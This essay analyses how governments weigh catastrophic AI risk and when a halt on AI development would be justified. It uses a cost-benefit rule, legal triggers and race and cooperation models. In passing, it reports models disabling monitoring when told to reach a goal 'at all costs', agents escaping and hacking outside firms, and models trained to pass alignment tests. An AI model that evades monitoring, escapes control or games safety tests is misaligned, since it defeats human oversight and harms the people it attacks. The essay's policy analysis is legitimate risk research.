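METR's published figures are ambiguous as well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. A sceptical official could reasonably accept the first explanation and a worried one the second.

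METR and Anthropic have also read the same material differently. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the report's case rested on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk.

By November, METR and Anthropic agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but they disagreed about the warning signs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the low risk but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. One government could cite the review's finding of low risk as reassurance, while another could cite its finding about the threshold as cause for alarm.

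Laboratory tests can also be interpreted in different ways. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled the monitoring. A sceptic would say that the instruction prompted the behaviour. A worried reader would answer that customers give careless instructions every day, and that a safe system should not treat them as permission to escape supervision. An experiment without that instruction could show how often models disable monitoring unprompted, but not whether a much more capable model would succeed in escaping supervision.

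Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests and little else. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that people are discussing how to audit safety claims before anyone knows what a checkable claim would look like.

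Expert estimates of AI risk leave wide room for disagreement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A separate group, asked only about such outcomes caused by people failing to control AI, gave a median of 10%. A narrower outcome cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question probably shaped many of these answers as much as any settled belief did.

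More discussion does not necessarily bring views closer. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, exchange arguments over several weeks. At the end, the worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds, but they expected that learning whether one of the most promising events had happened would close the gap by only about one percentage point.

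These people had the same evidence, had no national interest to defend and were strongly encouraged to agree. Their failure to agree strongly supports the idea that sincere people can look at the same facts and still make estimates more than a hundredfold apart. Estimates about the near future are easier to correct. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's report led many readers to expect faster progress.

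But ambiguous evidence does not explain why opinion divides by country. Every large government can find respectable experts on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, both advised Bengio's team. If governments consulted experts at random, their assessments would probably cluster near the middle. Something else leads them to listen to one side more than the other.

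### Is Europe really more cautious?

Many people would attribute the difference to national temperament, saying that Europeans regulate early in case something goes wrong, while Americans wait for proof of harm. The EU's AI Act, which makes developers assess severe risks in advance, seems to fit this explanation, as does Vance's complaint in Paris about precautionary regulation.

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested whether either side generally regulates risks more strictly. They listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and coded which side regulated each one more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference. Europe had become modestly more cautious relative to the United States since about 1990, but the most common result was no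 change in relative position.

Earlier writers had mostly compared famous disputes, such as those over genetically modified crops and hormones in beef, where Europe was stricter. Famous cases can mislead people about regulation as a whole. Vogel (2012), in *The Politics of Precaution*, studied prominent risks and found a clearer shift, with the United States often stricter before about 1990 and Europe often stricter afterwards. His results may still be the better guide to AI, because catastrophic AI risk is now prominent too and attracts similar publicity and political pressure.

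Neither study covers China or the question of stopping a whole technology. The larger problem with this explanation is that traditions change slowly, whereas Trump revoked Biden's safety order on his first day back in office and Burnham changed his mind in about four months. The Trump administration's unexplained action against two Anthropic models in June 2026 was also extremely precautionary.

#### What the public thinks

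A tradition of caution might be found among voters rather than officials. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, among the highest shares in the survey. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%, and the median across all the countries was 34%.

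*AI Monitor 2024*, an Ipsos survey of 23,685 adults in 32 countries, found a similar contrast. In China, 83% of respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the population, which probably raised its figure, but hardly by enough to account for the whole 44-point gap.

Official views of AI risk do not follow public opinion. Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, but their government is not among the most cautious. South Korea, where the public worries least, has one of the few laws that allow an emergency shutdown of AI. China's targets for AI adoption match its public's optimism, but the warnings in its technical documents do not.

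These surveys are weak evidence of what people think about catastrophic risk, because both asked about AI in ordinary life. Someone worried about losing a job or about fake videos counts as concerned, even if they have never thought about losing control of AI. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026. They do show that Trump's dismissiveness does not come from a relaxed public. In democracies, elections may close the gap between governments and voters, and the members of Congress who take office in January 2027 have more reason than Trump to reflect what voters say.

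### Who gains from which answer?

Governments' interests predict their stated views better than access or tradition does. The country with the leading companies opposes measures to slow AI development. Countries that want data centres talk about investment, and countries that import their AI ask for access to it. This can happen without governments lying, because an official whose career depends on attracting chip factories will hear the optimists more often and can easily believe them when the evidence is ambiguous.

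Britain's alarm also suits its interests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. A country in that position gains from international rules whether it thinks the risk is large or small.

Britain also earns money from checking AI systems. Firms and research groups that do this work provide 12,500 British jobs and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right help, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. The committee hopes Britain can lead the world in exporting such services. A real halt would hurt this business because testers need new models to test, so commercial interest would favour Burnham's four guardrails over a halt.

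Interests explain changes of view much less well. Britain's view changed between early autumn, when Narayan was complaining of "doomerism", and late November, while its industry and its lack of developers stayed the same. Burnham's office attributes the change to the AISI letter from de Zoete and Burnikell and to the surge in attacks, and the timing makes that believable.

American policy also changed while American interests stayed the same. On 9 October a new White House task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and two days later the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request about AISI. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, said that Trump's opposition to binding requirements "appears to be shifting". Trump still rejected brakes on development, and a duty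 to report incidents is small compared with a halt, but it does burden the companies whose lead he wants to protect.

### Telling sincere doubt from convenient doubt

A government that sincerely doubts the risk should change its mind when the evidence changes, while one that doubts it because doing so is convenient will find a new reason for the same answer. Several kinds of evidence could help to show which kind of doubt a government has.

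A change of government can change a country's conclusions about AI risk. The United States had the same companies, the same chips and much the same lead over China the day before Trump's second inauguration as the day after. Its position in the AI race therefore cannot explain why Trump cancelled Biden's safety order, so the outlook of the president and his party must have mattered. They may sincerely believe the danger is small, or they may be more willing to accept it.

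Unadvertised spending is also evidence of what a government believes, because it isn't meant to impress anyone. If officials called loss of control a fantasy but quietly paid for rehearsals of shutting down a data centre, their doubt would look insincere. The American testing centre's small budget is consistent with sincere doubt, but equally consistent with leaving the work to intelligence agencies, whose budgets are mostly secret. Spending on cyber defence shows little either way, since a government can fear hackers without fearing AI models.

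A government's standard of proof can be seen in which forecasts it accepts. The G20 principles play down hypothetical risks but call for governments to weigh the drawbacks of delaying new products. Those drawbacks are usually forecasts too, such as the loss of medicines that companies might have developed or growth that might have followed. An honest sceptic would doubt predicted benefits as much as predicted disasters. A government that accepts forecasts only when they favour building AI has probably reached its conclusion before weighing the evidence. The same is probably true of anyone who accepts every forecast of disaster and none of the benefits.

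The most direct evidence would be what advisers tell leaders in private. Trump calls the warnings a hoax, and if his officials tell him otherwise in briefings, he either disbelieves them or does not mean what he says. Briefing papers normally stay secret for decades, but Congress could act sooner. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that it subpoena Anthropic, an idea Mowshowitz supports, and this could give lawmakers METR's full assessment. If members of both parties read the redacted pages and stayed as divided as before, secrecy could no longer explain their disagreement.

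## How much risk would make a halt seem justified, and to whom?

Norland and Sudland, the two imaginary countries, could agree on the chance of catastrophe and still disagree about stopping, because their halt thresholds differed. None of the real governments described so far has published a figure for its threshold. A simple rule shows what such a figure depends on.

### A rule for one government

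On this rule, a government should halt if the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the cost of halting:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if work continues, r is the share of that risk a halt would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of halting.

Suppose that L is 1,000 and C is 10, so the loss from a halt is a hundredth of the loss from a catastrophe, and that r is 0.5. A government that puts p at 5% expects a halt to prevent a loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25. That is more than 10, so it halts. A government that puts p at 1% expects a halt to prevent a loss of only 5, so it carries on. The threshold is p = C ÷ (r × L) = 10 ÷ 500 = 2%, where the loss a halt is expected to prevent equals C.

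Governments with the same p can also part ways. Each government below puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the loss at 1,000:

| Government's situation | C | r | Threshold | Decision at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10 | 0.5 | 2% | Halt |
| It counts on AI for economic growth | 30 | 0.5 | 6% | Carry on |
| It has almost no AI industry | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4% | Halt |
| It doubts that researchers would use the time well | 10 | 0.1 | 10% | Carry on |
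| It expects rapid progress on safety during a halt | 10 | 0.9 | 1.1% | Halt |

The two governments that carry on would change their minds in response to more evidence of danger only if it raised p above 6% for the first and 10% for the second. It might be easier to help the first with the costs of halting, or to show the second how researchers would use the time a halt provides.

The threshold also depends on the kind of halt proposed. A three-month halt might cost 1 and remove a tenth of the risk, which gives a threshold of 1%. A twenty-year halt might cost 100 and remove nine-tenths of the risk, which gives a threshold of 11%. A government that puts the risk at 5% would accept the short halt and refuse the long one.

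Governments may disagree most about L, the size of the loss. A government that counts only its living citizens will estimate a smaller loss than one that also counts future generations. If counting future generations makes L a hundred times larger, the level of risk that justifies a halt falls from 2% to 0.02%, and almost any serious worry would be enough.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium starts to serve a state's own interest once the perceived loss is large enough compared with the value of winning the race to superintelligence safely. They put the chance that racing leads to catastrophe at 15%, a judgement drawn from surveys with quite different questions and answers. At that level, their rule favours a halt unless it costs more than 75. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns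 for such a moratorium.

### How much of the risk would a halt remove?

Governments rarely discuss r, although it matters as much as p. Stopping work for a year doesn't make the next model any safer unless people learn something in that year. r also depends on what other countries do, since a developer abroad may carry on.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan also separates the danger of running today's models from the danger of building stronger ones. A pause in development removes only the second, because existing models keep running.

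Gan's model covers a period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. If development continues at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, the chance can fall to 8%. That would make r about 0.9. The developer's customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

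*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a similar estimate for a 24-month pause that all sides respect. The chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 6.7% if the same period would last 18 months at full speed, but only from 87% to 26% if it would last 36 months. Changing this one assumption about timing lowers r from 0.92 to 0.70.

These models illustrate how a pause might work, but they are weak evidence of the true value of r because they rest on assumptions about how productive safety research would be. The exact value of r hardly matters to a government that puts the risk at around 80%. With L at 1,000 and C at 10, that government would halt even if it expected the halt to remove only 2% of the risk. The value matters much more to a government that puts the risk at 3%, which would need a halt to remove at least a third of it.

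People who propose numerical limits on risk also need to say what period the limits cover. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping each company's existential risk at 1% a month. Gan calculates that a steady risk of that size adds up to about 11% in a year. If a government's threshold were 2% for the whole of AI development, the risk from a single company at the cap would reach it in about two months.

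### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a catastrophe as a very large loss, but doesn't account for the fact that extinction, unlike a halt, can't be reversed. Some people would therefore make L infinite, but then any p above zero, even one in a trillion, would justify any halt, and the rule would no longer help anyone choose. It is more practical to keep L finite and add a margin for error, for example by halting at a 1% risk when the calculation gives a threshold of 2%.

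A government can also gain by waiting for evidence. Suppose it puts p at 3% because it sees a three-in-four chance that the true danger is 1% and a one-in-four chance that it is 9%. Halting now is worth 15 − 10 = 5. But if tests next year would show which figure is right, the government could wait and halt only if the danger was 9%. That halt would be worth 45 − 10 = 35. With a one-in-four chance of needing it, waiting is worth 8.75 on average, which is more than halting now, even though p is already above the threshold.

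Waiting for test results makes sense only if the government can still halt next year. If the chance of that is below about 57%, it should halt now. Barnett warns that governments may not be able to tell when they are about to lose the ability to halt, and recommends fairly cheap steps now that would preserve it. The tests must also be informative, because ambiguous results would leave the government's risk estimate at 3%, with a year less to act.

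The value of p is also uncertain. In Rosenberg and Karger's study, the worried forecasters ended up at 20% and the sceptical ones at 0.12%. The ordinary average of those figures is about 10%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. Both are respectable ways to combine forecasts, so a minister whose threshold for a halt is 2% could halt or carry on depending only on which method they used.

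### Triggers, and who has to prove what

Few laws or proposals ask anyone to estimate p. Most name a trigger, an event or condition that allows or requires someone to act.

| Kind of trigger | What sets it off | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can do something dangerous | Testers must show the ability, and the developer may then have to show that its safeguards work |
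| Incident | Harm has happened or is about to | The government must show the harm and connect it to the model |
| National security | Officials judge that a model threatens the country | The government must satisfy itself, often in secret, and the company must then argue against evidence it may not see |
| Ban until safety is shown | Nothing has to happen | The developer must show that its model is safe |

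The burden of proof matters so much here because the evidence is too ambiguous to show whether the next frontier model will cause a catastrophe. Whichever side has to prove its case will therefore usually lose, whatever the true risk is.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places most of the burden on the European Commission. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that officials would normally use in order: demanding documents from a developer, evaluating the model, and requesting measures. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, a panel of scientists can start this process by alerting the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk.

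The standard for acting is not especially high. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows officials to require a developer to reduce the danger once an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the Union as a whole, which is well short of proof of harm. They may also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". But someone has to do the evaluation, and Christoph notes that the unit responsible for the most powerful models is small.

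The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) moves part of the burden to developers that sign it, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. They must set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in their tests and failures in their safeguards. They must also explain that judgement to the AI Office and say what would invalidate the explanation.

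Developers therefore have to make a case for safety, but each decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the requirement to set these limits in advance as a safeguard, because developers cannot then loosen them just before a release. However, a company can still choose a lenient limit at the start.

A limit can also take effect too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one company's promise to stop development if it has not specified safeguards for its most dangerous category of model. The promise applies only once a model has reached that category, when it already exists and may be dangerous. It also doesn't require the company to prove that the safeguards work.

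The dispute over OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents is the first test of these powers, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that using a system internally may count as putting it into service. If that argument fails, the EU's trigger for a halt will not cover the stage at which a halt would do most good.

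#### The United States and China

The American government's most usable power, export controls, has a national-security trigger. When officials used it against two Anthropic models in June 2026, they did not have to wait for an incident or publish a finding. This is the easiest existing trigger to meet, and it could suit an emergency. But its use depends almost entirely on what a few officials believe, and foreign governments cannot predict when they will act. Export controls also govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to stopping a company from training a model in the United States. The AI Kill Switch bill would add a trigger based on incidents.

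China can suspend a public AI service, but mainly over illegal content. A chatbot that discusses a banned subject could therefore trigger a suspension more easily than an unreleased model that was learning to improve itself. The promised life-cycle standards could change this.

#### Red lines

Campaigners want governments to agree in advance on red lines, meaning things that AI systems must never do or developers must never build. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed several, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments still have no such agreement a few weeks before that deadline.

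A red line is a capability trigger, so it appeals to governments that disagree about p for the same reasons as the thresholds discussed at Seoul. But self-improvement is harder to define than self-copying, because AI takes over research gradually. The share of Anthropic's research that AI led rose steeply in 2026, yet there was no obvious day on which it crossed a line. The condition about human approval also has a weakness, because a company might satisfy it even if an employee approves hundreds of an AI system's plans a day without understanding them.

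#### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, as researchers use the term. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, followed by tens of thousands of others. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

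The statement puts the whole burden on those who want to build superintelligence. Its standard is very hard to meet because experts disagree so widely about the danger. It also leaves open who would decide that a consensus existed and how many dissenters would prevent one. Supporters see the difficulty of reaching a consensus as a reason not to build the technology yet, while sceptics think it makes the ban permanent in practice.

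Public support for the idea seems broad, at least in the United States. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. People can easily agree with that when a survey doesn't mention the drawbacks of a halt, so the poll suggests sympathy for the principle more than willingness to accept them.

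#### The draft agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 bases a similar ban on the amount of computing power used in training, so that inspectors could enforce it. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes a "pause button" that would prevent training runs above a set amount of computing power.

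The draft by Scher and colleagues sets strict limits. It would ban new training at 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models at 10²³. By comparison, the EU's rules for the riskiest models apply above 10²⁵ operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

Developers would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector before a medium-sized training run. If a developer broke the limits without permission, the treaty's members would assume it was trying to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would assume the same of a hospital group that trained an oversized diagnostic model without permission, although the draft lets officials exempt medical technology and other safe uses.

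A limit on computing power weakens over time as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that previously needed 9 × 10²⁴. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which is probably the hardest part of their plan to win support for.

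### One event, nine triggers

Suppose that in March 2027 an American developer tells the White House that an unreleased model now does most of the company's AI research. People still approve each major plan. The model has harmed nobody and has passed its safety tests. The company used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train it.

| Trigger | Would it fire? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU power to restrict or withdraw a model | Probably not | The company has not put the model on the European market |
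| Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice | Perhaps | Automating AI research is on the code's list of sources of risk, but the developer sets the tiers and judges the result |
| Incident reports under the same code | No | Nothing has gone wrong |
| American export controls | Only if officials want | They have no published test to apply |
| AI Kill Switch bill, if it became law | No | The model is not causing harm |
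| Chinese power to suspend a service | No | The model is not a public service in China |
| Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement | Unclear | People still approve the plans |
| Superintelligence statement | Yes, if the company is trying to build superintelligence | Scientists have not reached a consensus that it would be safe |
| Draft agreement | Yes, before training began | The run was 50 times the limit |

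No government has adopted either of the triggers that this event would most clearly meet. Existing legal powers mostly require a product on sale or an identifiable harm, and this event involves neither. The exception is American export controls, so a response might depend on whether the president still thought the danger was a hoax.

The event would also affect both sides of the rule. A government might raise p from 1% to 3%, because AI that builds better AI could escape human control. But if a model speeds up research, more is lost with each month of delay. If C rose from 10 to 40, the threshold would rise from 2% to 8%, and the government would have less reason to halt than before, even though it thought the danger had tripled. A government that plans to wait for a clear warning should expect to be strongly tempted to continue when the warning comes.

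### The case for a high threshold

Delay can also harm people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race but sets out the arguments for one. If AI that does what people intend could cure diseases and greatly increase economic growth, people who might have benefited will die or stay poor during a halt. By Gan's figures, a short delay might be fairly cheap. In the cheapest version of the plan, the developer spends 7.5 months on safety research, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of services. Scher and colleagues, however, want a halt that could last for decades, and they concede that it would mean giving up beneficial AI and hurting industry and financial markets.

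A halt could also slow the research that would make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument that researchers need powerful models to study and could also use them as assistants. If this is right, r is low and the threshold should be high. The objection is serious if a halt would stop all work, but weaker if it would stop only the training of more capable models, because researchers could still study today's models, which they are far from understanding.

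False alarms are a more awkward problem. A government with a 2% threshold should halt even when it expects that, 49 times out of 50, no catastrophe would have followed. This is justified if a catastrophe is a hundred times worse than a halt. But voters will see an expensive halt and no disaster, and by the third or fourth time they may elect someone who promises never to halt again. Halting too readily could therefore leave a government unable to halt when it matters most.

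Governments may also weigh the risk of losing ground to a rival. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing. The leader could therefore halt for several months without losing first place, though it would lose much of its margin. The value of that margin is uncertain, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would allow one country to dominate the others.

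### The case for a low threshold

The main argument for halting early is that there may be no chance to correct a mistake. Governments usually learn how strict to be from accidents, as they did with aircraft and medicines. They cannot learn that way from an accident that nobody survives, or one that leaves people permanently unable to control AI.

Scher and colleagues point out that delay also makes a halt harder to carry out, because dangerous models may already be in use and chips will be in more places. A later halt would therefore remove a smaller share of the risk.

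Governments may also underestimate p by considering only one danger at a time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe, including AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the technology, and a war to stop a rival from getting it first. They argue that these depend on largely different assumptions, so someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. Five independent dangers of 1% each would give about a 4.9% chance of at least one occurring. A government with a threshold of 2% would carry on if it considered any one of them alone, but halt if it combined them. However, the combined risk would fully count toward the case for a halt only if the halt reduced all five dangers, and a halt to training would do little about the misuse of models that already exist.

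The case for a low threshold is weakest on how a halt would end. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems. It is hard to see how researchers could build a convincing record on superintelligent systems while creating one is banned. A government that accepts a halt on slight evidence needs some assurance that the halt will not continue for thirty years on evidence that is just as slight.

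Under the draft agreement, the head of its technical body could tighten the limits on training immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would expire after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Governments could use the same approach for a halt, with a low threshold for the first month and a higher one for each extension. A government that puts the risk at 5% and would never agree to a twenty-year halt might agree to one on these terms.

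## How can one sceptical government undo a joint halt?

A sceptical government can undo a joint halt by staying out of it. If that country's developers carry on, the halt removes less of the risk, and governments that wanted to stop may decide that stopping is no longer worthwhile.

We can return to Norland and Sudland, using the figures from the one-government rule. Catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, halting costs each country 10, and a joint halt removes half the risk (r = 0.5), so the threshold is a 2% chance of catastrophe. Norland puts the chance at 5% and wants to stop, while Sudland puts it at 1% and refuses.

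### How the halt unravels

Suppose Sudland has so much computing power that a halt without it would remove only a tenth of the risk. Norland's threshold for halting then becomes 10 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000) = 10%. Norland's estimate of the danger is still 5%, which is now below the threshold, so it keeps developing AI too.

A small Sudland would do much less damage. But a government that halts while a rival continues may also lose customers, researchers or a military advantage. Some rows below add 10 to the losses from halting to account for this.

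| Who stays out | r | Cost of halting to Norland | Norland's threshold | Norland at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 10 | 2% | Halts |
| A country with few chips | 0.45 | 10 | 2.2% | Halts |
| A middling rival | 0.3 | 10 | 3.3% | Halts |
| A middling rival that would overtake Norland | 0.3 | 20 | 6.7% | Carries on |
| A country with much of the world's computing power | 0.1 | 10 | 10% | Carries on |
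| The same country, if it would also overtake Norland | 0.1 | 20 | 20% | Carries on |

If halting costs 10, Norland will do it as long as the halt removes more than a fifth of the risk. If halting costs 20, the halt has to remove more than two-fifths.

A country's share of the world's chips is only a rough guide to its effect on r, since even China's tenth is far more than one frontier training run needs. How far the holdout lags behind the leader matters more. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races to deploy risky technologies, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use such a technology unless it catches up with the leader. But a long halt gives it time to catch up.

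One holdout can also lead other governments to drop out. Suppose a third country, Westland, puts the risk at 2.5% and would join a halt that everyone joined. Sudland, now only a middling rival, stays out, which lowers r to 0.3 and raises the threshold to 3.3%. Norland's estimate is still above that, but Westland's is below it, so Westland drops out. This lowers r to 0.1 and raises the threshold to 10%, and Norland drops out too. The halt fails even though two of the three governments thought the danger justified a joint halt and neither changed its estimate.

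### Doubt about where the danger line is

A government may also leave others to halt, even when it shares their fears. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) studied this temptation through laboratory games about climate change, in which a group suffers a disaster if it does too little to prevent one. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no difference to cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when players were unsure what threshold would trigger the disaster.

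Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much doubt it took. In their experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the danger line, each member lost €15. Players first announced a non-binding pledge, then chose how many chips to buy.

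The line averaged 150 chips in every version of the game, but some groups knew only a range in which every value was equally likely.

| Where the line was | Groups out of ten that were sure to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
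| 100 to 200 | 0 (one group had about a 7% chance) | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between an uncertainty range of 10 chips and one of 20, as the theory predicted. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, the price minus the €0.05 it would have paid back. If everyone knows the line is at 150 and the group is exactly on course to reach it, holding back one chip costs that player €15. With a range of 10, a missing chip raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player is still better off buying it. With a range of 20, the expected loss is only €0.75, so the player is better off holding back. The saving and the expected loss are equal at a range of €15 ÷ €0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

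Doubt about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. If the loss might be €10 or €20 instead of a certain €15, a player who holds back the last chip still expects to lose €15 on average. Barrett wrote in an earlier theoretical paper, *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, that in such cases nature itself enforces the agreement.

For AI, the danger line would be the level of ability or amount of training at which people could no longer control a model. Nobody knows exactly where that line is, and the training limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and in the EU's rules for the riskiest models differ by a factor of ten. If governments behave like the players in the games, they could leave open whether losing control would kill everyone or only wreck the economy, but they would have to agree fairly closely on where the danger begins.

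Somewhat better science may not help. Groups still failed when the range was narrowed from 100–200 to 140–160, a cut of four-fifths. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a tipping point can be false, fail to appear, or come too late to act on. Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

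#### What the games cannot show about states

All the players in a group had the same information about the line and stood to lose the same amount. They shared a doubt, whereas Norland and Sudland disagree. The games therefore show that cooperation can fail without a sceptic, but not how much harder a sceptic would make it. Disagreement could do less harm than shared doubt if the worried players were certain enough to do more than their share.

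The students were also anonymous, bought their chips in a single round and could not punish anyone. Governments deal with each other for decades and can inspect and impose sanctions, so they may do better than the students did. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest measures such as trade restrictions where fear of crossing the line is not enough.

Governments may do worse than the players in one respect. If nine players had each bought all 20 chips, their 180 chips would have been enough to make up for a tenth player who bought none. But if Sudland does not halt, Norland cannot make up for it, because Norland can do no more than halt its own development.

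### Races between rivals who agree about the danger

Most mathematical models of AI races leave out disagreement about the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), for example, describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is equally bad for everyone, and all the teams know these odds.

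Their most surprising result is that knowing more about the teams' skills can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and their skills can differ by up to twice the advantage gained from dropping every precaution. Under the formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's skill, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. A team that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to skip precautions.

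*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends this model to two states and lets luck affect who wins. In this version, learning a rival's strength can reduce the danger, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, although those that discover they are close still cut corners on safety. On balance, openness makes the race safer than secrecy, unless even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

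In both models, "more information" means knowing how capable the teams are, and the teams already agree on how dangerous it is to skimp on safety. So neither result is a reason to withhold evidence of danger from a rival, unless that evidence also reveals how advanced one's own AI is.

### When the rivals disagree

Newer models still tend to give both sides the same beliefs. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that countries have the same information and see the same risks and benefits. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. However, one of their four possible outcomes, which they call "subversion", looks much like the case of Norland and Sudland. The leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

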